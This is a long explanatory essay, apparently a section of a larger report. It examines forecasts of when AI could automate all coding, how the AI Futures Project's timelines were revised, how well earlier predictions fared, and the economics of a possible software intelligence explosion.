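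Kwa therefore started from a standard economic formula that allows some replacement, in which output is code^β × other work^(1−β) and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With β at one half and no change in the other work, eight times the code gives √8, or 2.83 times the research output. He then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work:

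| Elasticity of substitution | Implied coding uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good replacement, a modest speedup is enough to make them spend most of their time on it.

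This stability is partly luck, as Kwa notes, because it is greatest when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4. At 45x it disappears, and the same formulas give 3.7x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 12x at an elasticity of 2. The newer, larger number is therefore a much weaker guide to how productive Anthropic's researchers are.

The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. With the central estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up important code less than unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to around 2x. Some of the extra code also has little value, such as a web page at METR that maps the dependencies between a project's tasks. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains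 after correcting for that is nearly worthless, the eightfold rise becomes 2.7-fold. The square root of that is 1.6x, which is very close to Greenblatt's guess.

Kwa estimates a speedup of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree. A speedup of 1.5x to 2.5x seems defensible for Anthropic's researchers in the first half of 2026. Their 4x figure is hard to reconcile with the code count unless AI also helped a great deal with work other than coding. AI progress as a whole speeds up less than the researchers do, because experiments also need chips.

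### From uplift to a date

Lifland and colleagues turn uplift into a forecast with a model that has only three inputs: uplift today, how fast it is growing, and the uplift at which the Automated Coder would exist. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The number of months left is then

D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

where U is uplift now, A is uplift at the Automated Coder and D is the time in which uplift minus one doubles.

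The model subtracts one from the uplift because an uplift of 1x means that AI saves no time. The result is the ratio of time saved to time left. At 2x, AI saves half of the coding time, so the ratio is 1, and at 5x it saves 80%, so the ratio is 4. At 20x, the ratio is 19 and the engineer spends 5% of the original time. The model thus assumes that this ratio keeps doubling at a steady pace until people have almost nothing left to do.

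Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three authors, chose 2x for uplift today, 5 months for the doubling time and 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Input changed | Doublings | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
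|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift now 1.5x | 5.2 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift now 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Automated Coder at 10x | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Automated Coder at 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
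| Automated Coder at 100x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

The finishing value matters least. Even if the Automated Coder needs an uplift of 100x instead of 20x, it arrives only a year later, which supports the reason given for preferring uplift to time horizons. The starting value matters more, but mainly if it is close to 1x. Between 1.5x and 4x, the range most of the argument is about, the dates differ by 13 months. The 1.04x in the table is the lower result from METR's second trial. Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound, and it describes the tools of late 2025.

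The doubling time matters most because the forecast wait is proportional to it. Each extra month of doubling time adds more than four months to the wait. It also has the weakest evidence of any input. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Adjusting for Mythos being better than Anthropic's usual trend lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who think growth is slower.

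He argues that staff may well exaggerate, but that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless they exaggerate more than they used to. This is true if they always overstate uplift minus one by the same factor. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed they were about 1.2 times as fast when they were working at 0.84 times their normal speed. If Anthropic's staff overstated their total speed by the same factor as METR's developers, their early answer of 1.25x was really below 1x, so uplift minus one was negative and no doubling time can be calculated from it.

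METR's survey suggests slower growth. The median worker put the value of their work at 1.3 times the no-AI level in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, so the gain over the no-AI level (uplift minus one) doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the model gives January 2029. But the same people expected only 2.5 times by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months and moves the model's date to late 2033. The questions covered all of their work, including the parts AI speeds up least, so coding uplift should grow faster. People have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Still, the model's date ranges from 2027 to 2033 depending on which survey answers it uses, so it doesn't deserve much confidence without better surveys.

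The trend may not stay exponential either. Lifland and colleagues expect it to speed up as the Automated Coder gets close. It could also slow down, because going from 10x to 20x means halving the last tenth of the coding time, which may contain the hardest work, such as finding a fault that only appears under heavy load. In the model, that step takes just over one doubling, or about five and a half months.

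A 20x coding uplift would raise engineers' overall productivity by less than 20x. If coding was half their job and the rest didn't change, the gain would be 1.9x under Amdahl's law. Kwa's basic formula gives 4.5x if they write 20 times as much code and all of it is as useful as before.

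## Forecasts of when AI could do all coding

Kokotajlo's date of May 2028 comes from the simplest version of a larger model, which the AI Futures Project has revised several times since 2025. The project's forecasts are more useful here than most because they give dates for coding. Surveys and prediction markets are usually about when AI will be able to do every mental task or every job, which people generally expect to take longer.

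### AI 2027 and its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the story, AI agents get steadily better at coding through 2026, and by early 2027 OpenBrain has almost fully automated its coding. AI then speeds up its own development so much that within about a year it is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

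Co-author Eli Lifland explained the choice of year in an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. When writing began in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that the main job left was to train it on those.

The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but many people took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction that all this would happen then. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, can still think the events will probably happen later. Kokotajlo's median for the explosive stage of progress had already moved to 2028 by publication, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text. The team kept the story in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading it as a fast case,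 at about the 80th percentile for speed.

The coding milestone in the scenario was the "superhuman coder", which is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder. It can do as much as the company could with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The two forecasting models behind the scenario gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for this milestone. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected the models had flaws nobody had found yet.

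### How the model gets from a trend to a date

He was right about the flaws. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both models in December. Its main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same ability out of half as many chips, effective compute has doubled. The model projects how fast the leading company will add chips and staff and improve its algorithms, with AI contributing more and more to the research. The AI Futures Project runs it many times with different inputs to get a range of dates.

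They also have to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder would need, because nobody can measure it in advance. Since August 2026 they have done this in three ways.

The original method extends the trend in METR's time horizon at 80% success until it reaches the horizon the forecasters think the Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo put the required horizon at three years in December and one year by April. He also assumed that each doubling would take less progress than the last. With steady doublings and his other December inputs unchanged, his forecast moved five years later, to 2034. If the horizon doubled every four months, as it had recently, the forecast was 2030 even with steady doublings.

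The second method uses coding uplift. Like the simple calculation, it takes today's uplift and its growth rate as inputs, but the model calculates the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, with a median of 32x. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up research and for changes in the supply of chips and staff, which the simple calculation leaves out.

The third method estimates the date from the leading AI developer's revenue. The AI Futures Project found that this revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks, and that the index was rising by about 15 points a year. It expects revenue growth to slow soon and uses five to seven times a year as the current rate. It then guesses how much revenue the leading company would have when the Automated Coder arrives. To use invented numbers, a company that earns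 $60 billion a year now and grows sixfold annually would reach $1 trillion in 19 months. If the milestone figure were $10 trillion, it would take 34 months. A tenfold error in the guess therefore moves the date by only 15 months, as long as revenue keeps growing that fast. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips the company uses to serve customers, neither of which has much to do with how well AI can code.

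Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and all three rely on the same projection of effective compute. An error in that projection would move every date in the same direction. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen those from the simple uplift calculation.

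Each author then adjusted the model's output by hand. Lifland moved his date later because the model may still contain mistakes and companies may run short of good training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier.

Since August, the forecasts have also explicitly assumed that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government action to slow it down. They still account for a limited supply of chips, since the model projects how many the company can get. Before August, the documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for government slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Anyone who expects regulation to delay AI would therefore expect the Automated Coder later than the published dates.

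### Four revisions in a year

The table gives the authors' overall forecasts after their adjustments. The ranges in brackets run from the 10% bound to the 90% bound.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (for the explosive stage) | 2030 | – | Original forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 (mid-2027 to 2085) | – | Less help from AI before full automation |
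| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) | Uplift and revenue added to the model |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic |

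The December revision came more from correcting mistakes in the old model than from news about AI. With Lifland's central inputs, the new model predicted the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than one version of the old model. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored that improvements get harder to find. It had also overestimated how much AI would help before then, and about half of that overestimate came from a bug. Three other changes added about a year each: new estimates of the time-horizon trend and other inputs, slower growth in chips and staff, and counting the chips that experiments need.

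Several newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction by years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their errors. Some had compared the old most likely year with a new median. Some had also attributed dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although those dates were based on Lifland's inputs.

In April the dates moved back towards the present, this time because of new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's new task suite and the results of newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one, a more subjective change he made because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year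 to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new pace, so this cut could account for around a third of the change in his date.

The August changes were small, but in November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger one in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Previously, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. They also put the chance of AI being able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

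In the model, AI masters coding before research, so this forecast implies an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. That hardly changes Kokotajlo's August median, but it moves Lifland's at least two years earlier.

The forecast draws on several methods. One kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and the median date among those was February 2027. That date would warrant caution if it were the only estimate, because the remaining simulations are extreme results from a model that has just made a large, unexplained error. Most of the simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on this filtering, gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one, based on what staff say about their own productivity, gave mid-2028.

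### Forecasters who disagree

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks it went too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has usually been more cautious. In 2026, while discussing Anthropic's 4x survey result, he estimated that the Automated Coder was about four years away, or around 2030. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought that a later milestone, the full automation of AI research and development, would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough to happen before 2028. This was partly because he didn't expect AI to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start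 of 2028. At METR's latest doubling time, AI would reach that level in early 2028, close to the date he considered too early.

Greenblatt has since changed his mind about the pace. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check is around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, while he had expected it to be about four times as long. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, he thinks the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. An Automated Coder would have to do both kinds of work, so when it arrives depends more on the tasks that are hard to check.

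Most other forecasts are for broader milestones. In December 2025, a combination of questions on Metaculus and Manifold, two sites where the public makes forecasts, gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. AGI is roughly AI that can do almost any mental task people can. GATE, a model from Epoch AI that starts from the computing power needed to match the brain, gave 2034 with its median inputs. An older model of the same type, by the researcher Tom Davidson, originally gave 2040. With newer data on chips and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

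AI researchers have given much later dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, discuss a large survey from 2023. The median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't expect the full automation of all occupations until 2116. Sarma and colleagues say part of the gap exists because the second milestone also requires companies to adopt the technology. But 69 years is a long time for adoption, and rewording the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Neither date is a good guide to coding, which is one of the things AI does best.

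Two forecasters can also expect the same test scores and still give very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this point about Lifland and the company Mechanize. They disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about AI's progress towards doing human work, so better forecasts of benchmark scores won't settle their disagreement.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

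The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress on each measure with the pace in the scenario. They estimated that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

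The results varied a lot. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, the scenario's forecast for mid-2025 was 85%, and the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The speed-up that AI gives to software research was far behind the forecast, partly because the starting estimate was too high. That speed-up matters more for a coding forecast than revenue does, so averaging all the measures may make the scenario look more accurate than it was. The average also depends on how it is calculated. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% or 84%, depending on the choice of mean or median.

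They also use this pace to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. Their dates imply that it arrives about 20 months into the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that progress would take 27 months, until mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 33 months, until early 2028. This assumes that the rest of the scenario will run at the same fraction of its predicted speed, although the later part relies much more on AI speeding up research.

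Most other forecasters instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Most members of one forecasting panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

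In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the researchers' forecast was about 28 years too late, the worst miss of the forecasts discussed here, and their date of 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task deserves little weight.

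Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon fits the same pattern, since it looked too low within weeks. Company leaders were the main exception. Todd found that they were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. If he meant Anthropic's code, it took about 15 months.

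In the survey Epoch AI scored, forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. Most of Todd's forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and he agrees that there hasn't been one. People who underestimated what AI could do were still right about jobs, so a good record of predicting AI capabilities doesn't show that someone can predict displacement.

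These scores support expecting the Automated Coder earlier than most surveys suggest and somewhat later than the scenario predicted. They don't directly test the forecast dates, because none of those dates has arrived.

### Do dates that keep moving mean anything?

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier. A manager deciding how many engineers to train for 2029 might reasonably ignore a forecast that can change so much in eight months.

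Kokotajlo's best reply is that he said in advance what would change his mind. In December he wrote that he would move his dates earlier if time horizons kept growing at the current pace, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He thought a slowdown was more likely than not. Horizons kept growing quickly and revenue rose sharply, so he moved his dates earlier. The survey of researchers was less stable than his forecasts, and nobody published a list of reasons for the changes. Its median date for AI outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, and its median date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier.

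Medians also move easily when a forecaster is very unsure. Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 50% chance by January 2029 and 60% by January 2030, so a shift of ten percentage points around those dates moves his median by about a year. Lifland's median moved more than two years earlier between December and August, but his 10% bound stayed at mid-2027 and his 90% bound stayed beyond 2070, so he thought throughout that the milestone could be very close or decades away. Those bounds are more useful for planning than the median.

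The direction of the changes is harder to defend. If a forecaster has already taken all the evidence into account, the next revision should be about as likely to move the date earlier as later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back four times in a row, from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and every update since has moved his dates earlier. Runs like these suggest that he reacts too little to each new piece of evidence. Mowshowitz similarly argues that people who updated on METR's estimate should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. But seven or so revisions are too few to be sure, and AI progress may have been slower than expected in 2025 and then sped up.

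Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts also stayed at least two years apart in December, April and August, although the two share a model and discuss the same evidence. When a reader pointed out that their forecasts for more general AI weren't converging either, Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Judgement alone therefore separates close colleagues' forecasts by about two years, so a date given to the nearest month is much less precise than it looks.

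In November they agreed on 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, mainly because of METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. At the low end, most of the case for moving Lifland's date two years earlier would disappear.

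## The argument that AI improving AI would bring the date forward

Building AI is one of the software engineering jobs that AI is taking over. If AI speeds up that work, better AI arrives sooner and speeds it up further, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. METR (2026) notes that people now use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from the slightest feedback to AI research that runs without humans. Here the term means a loop of any strength. By that definition the loop already exists, and the disagreement is about how strong it will get.

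The AI Futures Project's model already includes AI's help with research, so moving its dates earlier because of this argument would count that help twice. A straight extension of METR's time horizon trend leaves out any future strengthening of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

### The argument in five steps

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a full recent version. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the co-authors, as are people from OpenAI and Anthropic. In outline:

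1. Much of AI research is software engineering, so AI that can do software engineering can do much of AI research.
2. AI that does this work adds to the total research effort.
3. More research effort produces better AI sooner.
4. Each improvement adds enough effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.
5. Progress therefore accelerates.

The first step is a fairly safe assumption. AI researchers spend much of their time writing training code, running experiments and working out why they failed. This work happens on a computer and often produces a score, and AI companies have better records than anyone else of how their own staff work. Choosing which experiments are worth running is harder to score. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) mention a lack of research "taste" as one reason a shortage of people could still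 hold the work back.

AI could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. Models working on research tasks for up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens on average, so the same chips could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models. It also uses all the chips that now serve customers, but even 1% of them would be equivalent to 200,000 researchers.

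More research effort almost certainly helps at least somewhat. If AI companies had a tenth of their researchers, or their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would presumably slow a lot. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, because fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers just to keep up the same rate of progress.

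A full intelligence explosion would also come too late to bring forward the date of the Automated Coder, because the loop reaches full strength only when AI does all the research, and by then it must already do the coding. Only the partial help that AI gives before then can bring that date forward. The explosion could still bring forward the date when AI can do the rest of an engineer's job, at AI companies and elsewhere.

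### Three loops that run at different speeds

AI can improve AI through better software, better chips or more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, treats these as separate loops. The percentages are its rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, if regulation or conflict didn't interfere:

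| Loop | What AI would do | Time for one round | Chance of acceleration | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Find better algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new model, less to refine an existing one | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and manufacturing methods | Many months to adapt factories and print the chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
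| Chip production | Build and run chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The software loop, in which AI improves the algorithms behind AI, has the shortest rounds but is the least likely to make progress accelerate. Accelerating progress from better algorithms alone, with no additional chips, is called a software intelligence explosion. If robots can build robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots themselves is enough to make growth accelerate. With software, acceleration isn't guaranteed, because twice as many researchers may not find twice as many good ideas. But software research needs no factories, and AI companies can automate it using data they already have. If any loop affects software engineers' jobs within a few years, it will most likely be this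 one.

### The mathematics of the software loop

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A allows the same chips to run twice as many equally good AI researchers. Economists often model the growth of ideas like this:

dA/dt = k · E^λ · A^(1−β)

E is research effort, k is a constant, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and λ is lower if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

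Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with A and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = c · A^(λ−β)

Here c is a new constant that sets the starting speed. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and if it is smaller, the growth rate falls. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as the recent doubling time of training efficiency from software alone:

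| λ − β | Length of each doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 of the one before | 1.3 months | 26 months |
| 0 | The same | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times the one before | 16 months | 91 months |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take a little over two years in the first case and seven and a half in the last, although the inputs differ by only 0.4. AI still improves in the last case, but more and more slowly.

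In the first case, infinitely many doublings would take only 35 months in total, at which point the equation makes A infinite. Researchers who use such equations don't expect this. Software must eventually approach some limit, and the equation stops being a good description before then.

### How researchers estimate λ and β

The historical data can mostly be used to estimate the ratio λ/β, usually called r. If the number of researchers in a field doubles and its software efficiency doubles 1.4 times over the same period, r is about 1.4. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, that is, if λ is larger than β.

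Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared the number of people who had published papers in each of three areas of AI with the progress in that area. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. According to Chan and colleagues, the 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

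Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast as it is now after about a year and a half.

The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although people who work in parallel normally get in each other's way. The data are a poor guide to λ, and the forecast depends on it. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how quickly. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, a tenfold rise in pace would take about three years instead of one and a half.

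Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use λ = 0.6 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjust it for what it leaves out:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data, with no adjustment | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
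| Models also improve through fine-tuning and better tools after the main training | 4 |
| Research compute stops growing | 3 |
| Some past gains came from algorithms that only work on ever larger numbers of chips | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

None of these steps is unreasonable, but the result depends heavily on them. The first adjustment doubles r, based on small experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the remaining steps give an r well below 1, and the feedback loop fades. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and give about 60% odds that progress accelerates, at least at first.

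AI companies had more and more chips during the period these data cover, so some progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips, which would make r too high. It would be too low if one brilliant AI researcher could find things that any number of mediocre ones would miss, because the usual estimates treat having better researchers as equivalent to having more of them. The equations have also been checked only against fields growing by a few per cent a year, far slower than anything people would call an explosion.

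### The case for diminishing returns

Sceptics think the difficulty of finding new ideas will outweigh any speed-up from AI improving AI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among those who argue that diminishing returns or more basic constraints will prevent AI from rapidly advancing beyond human control. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, expects AI to become far better than people at completing coding tasks and finding bugs, but thinks the software systems it works on will be "largely subject to the same constraints".

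Diminishing returns alone don't settle the matter, though, because the equation already includes them. Computer chips are the standard example of a field where ideas have become harder to find, yet Forethought reports that each doubling of inputs to chip research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Chip progress has needed an ever-growing workforce because chips don't do chip research. If they did, the research workforce would have grown as chips improved. Lambert's objection is harder to answer. If progress depends on something that more AI researchers can't supply, such as research compute, λ is smaller than the historical data suggest.

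Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two other sceptics, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Davidson and Houlden expect several successive tenfold improvements. Even one tenfold improvement could bring later milestones forward by about a year if it came almost at once, because it would normally take 15 months at 4.5 months per doubling.

The feedback from better AI to faster AI research is probably still too weak to accelerate progress by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for it to do so, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and it has been rising. Over 15 points, about a year's progress, 9% compounds to a 3.6-fold gain in research productivity, compared with an eightfold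 gain at 15%. But they base the 9% on engineers' own reports of how much more productive AI makes them. If engineers overstate the growth in those gains, as they may well do, the true figure is below 9% and further from the threshold.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden also estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined progress from better software and more chips in a recent year.

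Their simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they expect software progress to speed up only 2 to 32 times at first, with a median of 8. In one of their calculations, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8-fold, because the researchers duplicate work and share the same chips. Making them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. A survey of five AI researchers gave 10-fold or 28-fold, depending on how the question was asked. The simulation uses a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easier improvements.

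This initial jump largely determines the odds. They assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve at six times its recent pace, and fitting in ten years requires 20 times. They treat the jump as equally likely to fall within any doubling between 2 and 32, which gives a 60% chance that it is at least 6 and a 17% chance that it is at least 20. The full simulation gives similar figures, 57% and 18%, because the runs in which the loop accelerates roughly offset those in which it fades.

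With the median inputs, each doubling at first takes 97% as long as the one before, so progress speeds up only slightly. It starts to slow once software has gone through about a sixth of the doublings available before it reaches its limit. A reader who accepts the initial jump in pace can therefore still expect several years of progress in one, even if she doubts that r is above 1. Even with r above 1, someone who thinks 900 times the labour would only double the pace should expect much less. The evidence for choosing between these views is weak, since it consists of five researchers' answers and a simple formula.

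Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers, so the 60% is best read as a rough estimate. They also assume that the company never pauses to check safety or to let its staff understand what the AI has done.

### How short a round can get

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding immediately into research. In practice, a company has to design, train and start using a better model before that model can help with the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord examined the effect of this delay in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026).

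He proved that growth can't reach infinity by any fixed date unless the time per round approaches zero quickly enough. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if no round can take less than three months, at most 16 fit into any four-year period, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains per round. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, continuing in the same way, they shrink too slowly and add up to an unlimited length of time.

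In Chan and colleagues' example, the smooth equation soon gives doubling times shorter than a large training run, which now takes three months or more. The third doubling takes 2.6 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If new models have to be trained from scratch, they can't keep up with that schedule unless training becomes much faster.

Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which AI researchers use some of their improvements to shorten training rather than make models more capable. For every five doublings of software, they use roughly one additional doubling to speed up training. The odds changed by no more than two percentage points. This is a partial answer, because it assumes that training can keep getting shorter for as long as necessary, which Ord doubts. The small change is also unsurprising if the initial jump determines most of the result. Companies can avoid some retraining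 by repeatedly improving an existing model, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

Ord thinks a more likely path is faster-than-exponential growth while rounds get shorter, then steady exponential growth at a much higher rate, and finally a plateau. He also warns that rising growth rates over a few months can't show whether progress is heading for a vertical line. Whether it is hardly matters for software engineers, because if AI research ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress, more than enough to invalidate a forecast for 2035.

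### What faster AI research would leave unchanged

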